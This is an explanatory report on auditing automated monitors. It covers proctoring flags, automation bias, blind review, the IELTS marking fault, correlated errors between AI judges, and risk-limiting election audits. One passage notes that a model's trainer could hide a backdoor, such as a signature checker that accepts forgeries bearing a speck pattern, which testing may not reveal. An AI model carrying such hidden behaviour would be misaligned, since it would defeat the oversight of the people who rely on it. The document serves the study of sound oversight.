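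Some institutions sift the flags before watching any video. At one New Zealand university, ExamSoft's software flagged 6,670 of 8,188 exams in a semester after the university asked for broad settings, according to Critic's *ExamSoft Flagged 80% of Exams for Review Last Sem*. Staff read the comments attached to the flags, watched 351 videos, investigated 13 cases further and confirmed ten. Sifting made sense because watching 20 minutes of every flagged exam would have taken more than 2,200 hours, but it would have missed anyone who cheated and whose flags carried harmless-looking comments.

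Careful review can clear many wrongly flagged candidates. EFF reports that California's State Bar eventually cleared 98 per cent of the candidates flagged in its October 2020 exam and implicated only 47. But ExamSoft had told the senators that trained people reviewed its recordings before an institution received them. If they did so for this exam, they left almost all the false flags in place.

ProctorU's new system also put a company reviewer between the software and the institution. The company's chief executive, Scott McFarland, wrote in Times Higher Education that this left faculty with 85 per cent fewer flagged incidents. That would save them time, but he did not say how many of the discarded incidents were real cheating, so the figure does not show whether the results became more accurate. EFF feared that teachers would trust the remaining flags more and check them less.

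### Why people accept a wrong suggestion

Even reviewers who look at a case may give the software too much weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. This bias can lead a reviewer to act on a false flag, or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong. Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, compared with the 57 per cent they would have scored by rejecting all seven without reading them.

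People caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Many exam flags require this harder kind of judgement, such as deciding whether a long glance away from the screen is cheating.

Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They let more wrong suggestions through but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it.

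If an exam board requires a written reason for clearing a candidate but not for confirming a flag, reviewers will probably confirm more false flags. A participant in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) raised a similar worry about Avola, a tool that recommends decisions to caseworkers. Caseworkers officially have the final say, but they may be short of time and have to justify any departure from the recommendation to quality-assurance staff. The University of Iowa makes it easier to clear a student by giving instructors a ready-made message saying that noise in the room probably caused the flag and that the instructor found no misconduct.

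Training and experience help less than one might hope. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Those given sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent. The others, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, averaged 73.3 per cent. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, scores on them fell by about 23 percentage points.

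*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the AI suggested the wrong category, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

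These experiments may exaggerate the problem, because the participants had no real patient or candidate in front of them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their own work, and the other studies that did this found much weaker bias.

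### A trial in which people and software did well

The best evidence for human review comes from a trial that Grimon and Mills ran in an American county's child protection service (*Better Together?*, 2025). Teams of about five social workers reviewed 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided which families to investigate. For a random selection of the reports, they could consult an algorithm that scored from 1 to 20 how likely a child was to enter foster care.

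Children whose cases came with an algorithm's score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. The social workers, who worked in a group and were free to ignore the score, did not simply follow it. Because the score summarised a family's history, they had more time to discuss the new allegation, which the algorithm's data did not include.

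Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they couldn't test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible. The trial therefore shows that software can improve human decisions, but it is weaker evidence that adding a person will make up for the flaws in poor software.

Letting reviewers disagree with an AI is not enough if they can't recognise bad advice or don't want to reject it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking choose between pairs of applicants. Some received advice from an AI that used gender and nationality, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Others received advice from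 an AI that ignored both.

Participants followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases. Choosing between the two applicants at random would have matched the advice half the time, so they were not following it blindly. But they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. In later interviews, they said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

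### Reviewing flags cannot reveal the misses

In all the reviews of exam flags described above, the reviewer knew that the software had flagged the candidate, and often knew which moment of the video to watch. In a blind review, the reviewer receives a mix of flagged and unflagged cases without knowing which are which.

Reviewing only flagged cases is quicker, but it measures the monitor's errors poorly. If a reviewer agrees with a flag partly because the software raised it, the agreement makes the software look more accurate than it is. Even a good reviewer never sees the cases the software didn't flag. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as well as on their competence.

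The exam example shows how much this can hide. Here are two possible versions of it, with the same 10,000 candidates.

| | Few misses | Many misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheats flagged** | 90 | 90 |
| **Honest candidates flagged** | 495 | 495 |
| **Cheats not flagged** | 10 | 900 |
| **Sensitivity** | 90% | 9% |

A perfect reviewer of the 585 flags would find 90 cheats in both versions, and so could not tell which version was true. If the board also reviewed 500 of the 9,415 unflagged candidates, chosen at random, that sample would probably contain one cheat or none in the first version and about 48 in the second. If the reviewers found none, the board could be about 95 per cent confident that the software had missed no more than about 56 cheats, and so had a sensitivity above 60 per cent.

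*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a real example in which a language model labelled LinkedIn records. A blind reading of 350 of them found eight false positives and 62 misses. Checking only the records the model had flagged would have revealed the eight false positives but none of the misses. After the developers added a rule about location, the misses in such a sample fell to 28 and the false positives rose to 12.

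A blind reviewer can still miss facts that aren't in the record. In SNAP, the American food benefits programme, states draw a random sample of households every month. Auditors re-examine each household's file, but also interview the household again and collect further information, so they can find income from a job it never declared. Chohlas-Wood (2026) points out in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* that software reading only the documents in the file would almost never flag such a case.

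Reviewing flagged cases may still be the cheapest way to correct mistakes. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, staff checked cases before any money went out. Choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags, because staff could use the flags to see where to look. The simulation assumed that 80 per cent of flags would be correct, a far higher share than for the exam software in California. An agency could use flags to correct payments and keep the random sample to find out how many errors remain.

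### Reviews that check the reviewer

For a second reading to be blind, the new reader should not see the flag, the score or the first reader's opinion, and the batch should include unflagged cases. By that standard, the TOEIC listeners were not fully blind, because they heard only recordings that the software had matched. The Twente reviewers were not fully blind either, because they were guided by their software's suspicion levels.

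Blind reading is slow because the reader doesn't know which minute of the video to watch, so 500 one-hour exams would take 500 hours. A faster but partial remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's, which Green says can help. This reduces the flag's influence, but it can find missed cases only if reviewers also review some unflagged ones.

An exam board can measure how often its reviewers make mistakes by mixing in cases with known answers. It could film 50 volunteers taking an exam honestly and 50 cheating, then add the recordings to the review queue with false flags on the honest ones. If reviewers confirmed ten of the 50 false flags, the board would know that they wrongly confirm about 20 per cent of such flags. In the earlier example, where reviewers made this mistake at the same rate, most of the people punished were innocent.

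Boards need to know what share of errors their reviewers catch, however well they choose cases for review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method for choosing which AI decisions an expert should check, so that no more than a set share of errors escapes review. The guarantee assumes that the expert is always right. If reviewers catch only 31 per cent of a certain kind of error, as in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, most errors of that kind will remain even if a reviewer sees every one.

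Institutions should also record how often reviewers overrule the software. EFF has asked exam companies to publish how many videos people review and how many flags they dismiss, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. If test cases suggest that 85 per cent of flags are false, reviewers who dismiss only 10 per cent are probably approving flags without much thought. A high dismissal rate is harder to interpret, because the software may be poor or the reviewers too lenient.

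Comparing reviewers also helps. If an exam board assigns flags at random, and one reviewer clears 90 per cent of candidates while another clears 40 per cent, the outcome depends heavily on who reviews the flag. The board could then give both reviewers the same test cases to find out which one is making the mistakes.

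## Who checks the monitor?

An exam board can test its software the way it tests its reviewers, with cases whose answers it already knows. But the people best placed to run such tests often gain little from finding a fault. From August 2023 to September 2025, a computer system wrongly marked parts of IELTS, an English test that people take for visas, jobs and university places. It gave 62,794 people incorrect results before the company that ran it noticed.

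### Testing before and after launch

A trial on cases with known answers measures sensitivity directly, but it takes many cases to show that an error rate is low. If a monitor flags none of n honest candidates, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. The board in the earlier exam example needed a rate of about 0.1 per cent for nine in ten flags to be correct. To show that the monitor met this, the board would have to test it on about 3,000 honest recordings and get no false flags.

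The known cases must also resemble the real ones. Workado, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, advertised it as 98 per cent accurate. In 2025 the FTC, America's consumer protection regulator, alleged that the company had trained its model only to classify academic writing. According to the National Law Review, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53 per cent, barely better than chance. Workado settled the case, and the FTC's final order bars it from advertising the software's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

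Even when a trial uses realistic cases, its results may not apply elsewhere. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that language models scored Estonia's national exam essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters. But according to *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), agreement between machine and human marks depends on the model, its instructions and the university. That paper cites earlier research in which machines were more lenient than instructors on weak essays and harsher on strong ones. A university would therefore have to test the software on its own students' work, using the same model and instructions as in real marking.

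An institution can also run the monitor in real conditions without letting it decide anything, as North Carolina did with signatures and Albania with ballots. Those trials exposed problems that a laboratory test could easily miss, such as barcodes the machines struggled to read and staff who tired as the night went on. But because nobody knows the true answer in every case, real-world trials reveal practical problems better than they measure how much fraud the monitor misses.

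Checks need to continue after launch because the software, the records and people's behaviour all change. Staff can check a random sample of cases by hand each month, mix in some cases whose correct result they already know, and investigate any sudden change in the number of flags. They should also repeat the original tests whenever the software or the systems that supply its data change.

### Two years of wrong IELTS marks

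Cambridge English, part of the University of Cambridge, develops and runs IELTS. Examiners mark the speaking and writing papers, while software marks listening and reading using fixed rules, with no machine learning. One system stores the test and sends each candidate's answers, along with the answer key, to a second system that compares them.

The fault arose in the transfer between the two systems, according to the *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026) from Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator. It affected on-screen questions in which candidates fill gaps in a sentence. Some answer keys arrived in the wrong order, so the software could reject a correct answer and accept a wrong one. The software also gave no mark for some correct answers that contained an accent or umlaut, which it should have ignored.

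| | Number |
|---|---|
| Tests processed | 7,786,614 |
| Tests with a wrong mark | 93,865 |
| People with a wrong component result | 62,794 |
| Overall scores raised after correction | 20,602 |
| Overall scores lowered after correction | 1,115 |

All but two corrections to overall scores were half a point on a scale from 0 to 9. Cambridge English found that wrong results had affected four people's eligibility for a visa, and all four later passed a resit. Ofqual found no evidence of serious harm elsewhere, but it could not fully establish how universities and employers had used the results.

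Candidates had little chance of spotting the fault, since a bad day could also have cost them half a point. Random checks would have been much more effective. About 1.2 per cent of tests had a wrong mark. If those tests were spread evenly over the two years, staff who re-marked 100 random tests a month would have had a 70 per cent chance of finding an error in the first month and 97 per cent within three. They would have needed the original answer key, because the scrambled copy would have led them to the same wrong marks.

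Cambridge English discovered the fault in September 2025, when it fixed its error-monitoring. The company therefore had some continuing checks, but they apparently could not detect this fault before the fix. An independent audit traced the causes to a modernisation programme that began in 2019, during which the company made changes without adequate testing or documentation.

In June 2026 Ofqual fined Cambridge English £875,000, or about £14 for each person with a wrong result. The company also spent more than £6 million on refunds, support for candidates and repairs. These costs were a much stronger reason to find the fault early than the fine was.

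### Who can see a fault, and who wants to find one?

| Checker | What they can see | What they gain from finding a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor** | The code, the training data and complaints from all its customers | A better product, but also repair costs and lost sales |
| **Institution that bought the monitor** | Its own records, flags and complaints | Fewer mistakes, but it may have to admit a bad purchase |
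| **Regulator** | Documents and reports that it can demand | Evidence that it is doing its job, unless it had approved the system |
| **Outside researcher** | Mostly the monitor's results | A publication, but perhaps also a lawsuit |
| **Court** | Evidence in the disputes that people bring | Nothing either way |
| **Second AI** | Whatever records its operator supplies | Nothing itself, so its operator's interests matter |

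Vendors know the most about their software but have reasons both to look for faults and not to. The same is true of institutions that build their own tools. Britain's largest audit firms, for example, did not formally measure whether the tools they built improved audits.

An institution can improve its chances of catching errors by showing results early to people who know the cases. Massachusetts gives school districts preliminary results from its state exams and time to report problems. In July 2025 a teacher in Lowell noticed some odd essay scores, Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The AI had given one essay 0 out of 7, and the teacher thought it deserved 6. The testing contractor then re-examined random batches of essays and corrected the scores by early August. The errors affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, a far smaller share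 than in IELTS, but a zero for a good essay is much easier to notice than a missing half-point.

Institutions also have reasons to drop checks once they trust the software. In New Jersey, a person and a machine used to score each essay, and a second person read it if the two scores differed widely. The state has since moved away from giving every essay both scores, according to Government Technology. That saves money, but it removes a comparison that could reveal a new fault almost immediately.

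Buyers can sometimes recover money from a vendor. Meazure Learning agreed to pay California's State Bar $5.25 million to settle claims that it had oversold its ability to run the February 2025 bar exam largely online, as reported in California Courts Newsroom's *Calif. State Bar Settles Suit Against Exam Vendor for $5.25M* (2026). But that exam failed publicly, and a buyer has less reason to look for mistakes that nobody has noticed.

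Regulators can demand documents that outsiders never see, but a good report from a company soon goes out of date. In January 2020 an Ofqual audit found significant weaknesses in Cambridge English's controls, and the regulator raised concerns about errors in the company's marking keys. The company promised improvements. Ofqual's *CAE Undertaking* (2020) records that the regulator was satisfied with the company's written report and closed the case in December 2022, but the IELTS fault began eight months later.

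Once the fault was known, Cambridge English planned to correct every result that was too low but only some that were too high. It agreed to correct them all after Ofqual, the regulator, objected. Under a new agreement published by Ofqual (2026), the company must report its progress every two months and confirm by October 2027 that it has kept its promises. The action plan is unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge whether the new checks would catch a similar fault.

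People who rely on the results can also act as checkers. Ofqual fined Pearson, another testing company, £750,000 in December 2025 over malpractice in its English test, after universities noticed that some students' English did not match their scores (Times Higher Education's *IELTS test provider fined £875,000 over marking failures* (2026)). But universities may notice only the scores that were too high, because they never meet the applicants they rejected over a mistakenly low score. About 95 per cent of the corrections to overall IELTS scores were upwards, meaning the original scores had been too low.

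Courts can compel people to produce evidence, and judges have no product to protect. But courts usually become involved after the harm has occurred, as in the TOEIC cases, and they decide the legal question before them, which may not be whether the software works.

### A critic in court

Ian Linkletter's dispute with the exam-monitoring company Proctorio was about confidentiality. Linkletter was a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia, and in 2020 he argued on Twitter that the company's software distressed and harmed students. That August he set up a test course with himself as instructor and opened Proctorio's help pages, which contained YouTube training videos that only people with the links could watch. He tweeted links to seven of them.

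Proctorio disabled the links and on 1 September sued him for breach of confidence and copyright. The next day it obtained a temporary injunction without notifying him. It also wanted to ban him permanently from sharing the material, according to its lawyers, Fasken (2024).

Linkletter asked the courts to dismiss the case under a provincial law that protects public debate from lawsuits. In 2022 a judge struck out parts of Proctorio's claim and narrowed the injunction, but let the rest of the case continue. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld that decision in *Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated* (2023), and in January 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada (2024) refused to hear a further appeal.

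These rulings decided only that Proctorio's claims were strong enough to proceed, not whether Linkletter had broken the law. Proctorio said that it was protecting confidential material, not suppressing criticism, and that the videos could help students cheat and help competitors copy its product. The first judge acknowledged that there was no concrete evidence of this harm and that much of the information was already public, though scattered. But the courts held that Linkletter could have expressed his views without sharing the links.

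That distinction protects critics' opinions better than their evidence. Critics who cannot show how the software works have to ask the public to take their word for it, and few researchers could afford more than three years of litigation in order to show it. When universities buy monitoring software, they could reduce this risk by insisting on the right to let outsiders test it and publish the results.

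### Can a second AI check the first?

Running a second AI is cheap compared with paying a person to check every case, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two monitors misses a share q of the cheats, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both monitors always miss the same people. The share that both miss is:

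q² + ρq(1 − q)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of cheats, 1 per cent get past both when the monitors' errors are independent, and 5.5 per cent when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Shared false alarms matter even more. In the earlier example of 10,000 exam candidates, one monitor had a precision of 15 per cent. Suppose the board adds a second monitor with the same error rates and acts only when both flag a candidate.

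| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheats flagged by both** | 81 | About 86 |
| **Honest candidates flagged by both** | 25 | 260 |
| **Precision** | 77% | 25% |

If the two monitors' errors were independent, most of the people flagged by both would be cheats. But if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, three-quarters of the people flagged by both would be honest, even though a board might think two monitors that agree are very unlikely to be wrong.

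*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often make the same mistakes. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

This was also true of much newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With an error rate of 8 per cent, the formula implies that two such models would both be wrong in about 4.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent if their errors were independent.

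Adding more models brings diminishing returns. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, the models are worth roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families and found an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time. However, Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

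A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5 per cent of questions correctly, but a vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but voting offered no way to tell which model was right.

Panels of models sometimes help. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, combined 21 set-ups that used different models and prompts. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every member. Models from different families shared fewer errors than models from the same family, so adding a model from a new family made more sense than adding another version of the same model.

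People's errors are correlated too, though perhaps less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models on forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

These experiments tested language models, not signature checkers or exam cameras, so an institution should measure the correlation between its own monitors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted cases to find shared mistakes. The records may cause correlation as well as the software, because two programs given the same blurred signature lack the same information. An exam board would probably learn more from a second monitor that compares candidates' answers than from one that watches the same webcam video.

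### Do AI systems favour AI writing?

If a second AI reads the first one's written report, it may also be swayed by the style. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models compare résumés written by people with versions the models had produced themselves. Most models favoured their own versions, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. Telling the model to ignore who had written a résumé reduced the bias, as did a vote that included smaller models.

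Other research casts doubt on whether models favour their own answers in particular. A model that prefers its own wrong answer may just be unsure which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced such answers with equally wrong ones from other models. The judges often chose those too, and on average this uncertainty explained about 90 per cent of the apparent self-preference.

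Models may instead favour AI writing in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions of products, research papers and films. All five favoured GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones, choosing them 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while people chose them 36 per cent of the time. Żatuchin found no clear sign that models gave their own writing an extra advantage, although the data could not rule out a small one.

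Buying the second AI from another company may therefore not remove this bias. A safer approach is to give the second AI the original video, signature or ledger and withhold the first monitor's explanation. The institution can still check the explanation after the second AI has recorded its own verdict.

### Where can the chain of checks stop?

Testing has limits however many checkers take part. Theoretical work shows that whoever trains a model could hide behaviour in it that testing does not reveal. For instance, a signature checker might accept any forgery that carries a particular pattern of specks. An election office could use cryptography to prove that it had run the approved model on every envelope, but that would not show that the model's answers were right. Proof that Cambridge English had run its approved marking software would not have helped the IELTS candidates, because the software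 used a scrambled answer key.

Every checker can make mistakes, so in principle each needs its own checker. Cambridge English's error-monitoring was supposed to catch faulty marking but needed fixing itself. Ofqual oversaw Cambridge English but depended heavily on the company's reports. Another body reading Ofqual's reports would have done little to find the fault, because it would have been even further from the candidates' answers.

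The chain of checks can reasonably stop at one that goes back to the original record, does not depend on the monitor, and can be repeated by someone who would lose from a mistake. The Lowell teacher read the essay itself. Indonesian volunteers compared published totals with photographs of the tally sheets. A hand check of paper ballots works the same way. These checkers can be wrong, but others can challenge them by looking at the same essay or ballot.

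How many cases to check depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Re-marking 100 IELTS tests a month would have meant about 2,500 over the two years, far less work than correcting more than 62,000 people's results. A low-stakes practice test might not justify that much checking.

Some processes leave no record that could show whether the monitor's verdict is right. The Twente recordings, for example, held too little evidence to expose three of the cheats, so neither another reviewer nor a better AI could have caught them from the recordings. An exam board that relies on such recordings can say that it found no sign of cheating, but it cannot certify that nobody cheated.

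## Can a result be certified without trusting the monitor?

An election office can confirm who won without trusting its counting software, as long as it has reliable paper ballots and checks a random sample of them by hand. If the winner leads by 10 points, the check requires about 600 ballots on average, whether 50,000 people voted or 50 million. Exam boards and audit firms can use similar sampling to look for cases that their monitors missed, but an exam often leaves no record as dependable as a paper ballot. Publishing evidence can also endanger the secrecy of votes. In 2026 a researcher used an AI agent and public records to recover the order in which people in Georgia had cast 1.52 million ballots.

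### Software that nobody has to trust

The principle comes from Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*. They call a voting system software-independent if an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the result.

A scanner that reads paper ballots can meet this standard, because people can count the same ballots by hand. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory does not, because if its program moves one vote in 20 to the wrong candidate, a recount repeats the false total. The standard applies equally to fixed rules and neural networks, since it doesn't depend on how the software works.

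Somebody still has to look for the error. In 2012 the statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner argued that officials should produce convincing evidence that the declared winner really won, an approach they called evidence-based elections. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues write in their paper *Minerva* that this takes a well-kept paper record that voters have verified, a "compliance audit" to check whether officials protected the paper properly, and a risk-limiting audit to check the count.

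Indonesia and Albania protected their results by counting every ballot by hand, but a risk-limiting audit usually needs only a sample. Appel and Stark (2020) point out in *Evidence-Based Elections* that hand counting has its own faults, and they regard no method of counting votes as infallible.

### How a few hundred ballots can confirm a winner

A risk-limiting audit caps the chance of confirming a wrong outcome. The cap is called the risk limit, written α, and is often 5 per cent. In the simplest kind, a ballot-polling audit, people draw paper ballots at random and read the votes on them. Lindeman, Stark and Yates, in *BRAVO*, set out the best-known method. With two candidates, it works like this:

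1. Officials secure the paper ballots and list how many are in each box.
2. After announcing the machine count, they draw ballots at random. Rolling dice in public to start the draw stops anyone from predicting which ballots they will check.
3. People read each ballot and update a running score, T, which starts at 1.
4. If T reaches 1/α, the audit confirms the winner and stops. Otherwise officials draw more ballots or count them all by hand, and the full hand count then decides the result.

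Let s be the winner's reported share of the votes for the two candidates. The update rule is:

- for a vote for the reported winner, multiply T by 2s;
- for a vote for the reported loser, multiply T by 2(1 − s).

A ballot with no valid vote for either candidate leaves T unchanged.

Suppose the machines gave the winner 55 per cent of the vote and the risk limit is 5 per cent. Each vote for the winner multiplies the score by 1.1, each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.9, and the target is 20. If the first 600 ballots split 330 to 270, matching the machine count, the score reaches 20.2 and the audit stops. If they split 300 to 300, the score is only about 0.05, and officials have to keep checking ballots.

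The rule works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and each time bets a tenth of their money that the next ballot is for the reported winner. If the race was a tie, the bets are fair, and a gambler who makes fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If the reported winner lost, the chance is even smaller. An audit that confirms the result only when the gambler reaches $20 will therefore confirm a wrong winner at most 5 per cent of the time.

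If a result is wrong, the audit has at most a 5 per cent chance of confirming it, however common wrong results are. The share of confirmed results that are wrong does depend on how common they are, and it will be far below 5 per cent if wrong results are rare. The precision of a monitor's flags also depends on this base rate.

To estimate how many ballots an audit needs, let m be the winner's margin as a fraction, so that 10 points is 0.1. If the machine count is right, each ballot adds about m²/2 to the logarithm of the score, on average. The logarithm has to reach ln(1/α), so the expected sample is about:

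2·ln(1/α)/m²

The table uses a risk limit of 5 per cent. Its last column is for a comparison audit, in which people compare each ballot they draw with the machine's record of that ballot.

| Winner's margin | Ballot-polling audit, average sample | Comparison audit, if every ballot matches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 | 30 |
| 10 points | 600 | 60 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 120 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 300 |
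| 1 point | 60,000 | 600 |

The formula for the sample size doesn't include the number of voters, which matters only in small elections. A town with 20,000 ballots and a 2-point margin might as well count them all. Very close races need large samples everywhere. Confirming Joe Biden's 2020 lead in Georgia, 11,779 out of about five million votes, would have required an average sample of more than a million ballots. Tightening the risk limit adds far fewer ballots. Lowering it from 5 to 1 per cent raises the sample for a 10-point margin from about 600 to 920.

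BRAVO can also lead to a full hand count when the machines reported the right winner. If the winner's true share was 52 per cent and the machines reported 55, the score would fail to reach 20 nearly half the time. The hand count would then confirm the winner, so this kind of false alarm creates extra work but doesn't deprive anyone of their vote.

Comparison audits need fewer ballots than ballot polling, which is why Stark (2022) calls polling less efficient. Each vote that software moves from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two votes, so to create a false 2-point lead, the software must misread at least 1 per cent of the ballots. In that case, 300 randomly chosen ballots would all match their records less than 5 per cent of the time. However, the machines have to keep a separate record of every ballot, and those records can threaten secrecy.

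### When the paper is wrong

The guarantee concerns what the paper ballots would show. In *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)*, Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues (2018) define a wrong outcome as one that a full hand count of the ballots would contradict. If somebody has swapped a box of ballots, even a correctly conducted audit may confirm the wrong winner. Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2023) warn that no audit can show who really won if the record of the votes is untrustworthy.

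Machines can also put the wrong vote on paper. Georgia's voters choose candidates on a touchscreen, which prints a ballot that they put in a scanner. If the machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, every later count will repeat the error. Niesse, a reporter at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, writes that critics raised a similar objection to an earlier Georgia audit, saying it might not detect manipulated ballots. Officials replied that the paper ballots let them check the computers and that there was no evidence of tampering.

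A compliance audit can catch some of these problems, for example by checking the seals on boxes and comparing the number of ballots with the number of people who signed in to vote. But if the voting system supplies the list of boxes and leaves one out, nobody can draw a ballot from that box. After a 2018 audit in Orange County, California, Verified Voting (2020), a non-profit that works on election technology, reported that compiling the list without relying on the voting system could be difficult.

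Even a perfect paper record doesn't show whether the right people voted. An audit of the ballots, like the recounts in Fulton County, can't establish who signed the envelopes. In West Bengal, officials removed eligible people from the roll, so those people left no ballots to sample. In Falta, tape over the buttons stopped people from choosing a candidate, but a paper record could still have matched the machines perfectly. Software that checks signatures or voter rolls therefore needs a separate check against evidence about the voters.

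### Sampling the cases that nobody flagged

Suppose an exam board picks 300 unflagged candidates at random and investigates each one by a method that doesn't rely on the monitor. If a share q of all unflagged candidates cheated, the chance that the sample contains no cheats is:

(1 − q)^300

This is about 5 per cent when q is 1 per cent. So if the investigators find no cheats, the board can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of unflagged candidates cheated. If they find three, the upper limit rises to about 2.6 per cent. As with ballots, a sample of the same size works for a much larger exam.

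In the earlier example of 10,000 candidates, one per cent of those not flagged would still mean 94 missed cheats, more than the 90 that the monitor caught. To be confident that the monitor had missed no more than ten, the board would have to investigate more than 2,000 unflagged candidates.

An election audit can also tolerate scattered errors because it only has to establish who won, whereas an exam board issues a separate result to every candidate. A clean sample would justify saying that cheating was rare overall, but it would not show that any particular unflagged candidate was honest.

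The calculation assumes that the investigators recognise every cheat in the sample. They may miss many if they only watch the same webcam video again. At Twente, human reviewers suspected one of the six cheats. If investigators catch only one cheat in six, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that fewer than about 6 per cent of unflagged candidates cheated.

Company auditors are often better placed because they can check original invoices. But the best evidence comes from outside the company, since managers who invent a sale can also forge the invoice. An auditor should therefore ask the customer or the bank directly.

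One large false entry in a ledger can matter more than a thousand small ones. Auditors can account for this by sampling individual pounds and checking the entries that contain them, which makes a £10,000 entry ten times as likely to be checked as a £1,000 one. Suppose a company reports £100 million of sales and an auditor draws 300 of those pounds at random. If the entries containing them are all genuine and correctly valued, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the company has overstated its sales by less than about £1 million.

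But a sample drawn from the ledger can't reveal a debt that the company never entered. To look for unrecorded debts, the auditor has to start with another source, such as suppliers' bills, and check whether each bill appears in the ledger.

### What can replace a paper ballot?

An exam board usually keeps the answers, so it can mark them again. But if a candidate hid notes below the camera's view, the board has no record to check and has to use something else.

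A supervised resit shows what a candidate can do now, but an honest candidate may have forgotten the material, and one who cheated may have studied since. An oral exam about the candidate's own answers is quicker, and stolen solutions are less help in preparing for it, but it can penalise people who are nervous or speak the language less well. Either could give a board reason to investigate further, but not direct evidence of what happened during the original exam.

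Resits are more useful for judging a whole exam. Suppose 300 randomly chosen candidates sit a second paper of equal difficulty, and a person's score typically changes by 10 points for innocent reasons. The average change across all 300 would be accurate to within about 1.1 points. If 10 per cent of candidates had gained 20 points by cheating, the average should fall by 2 points, which the board would probably notice. If only 1 per cent had cheated, the fall would be 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from innocent variation.

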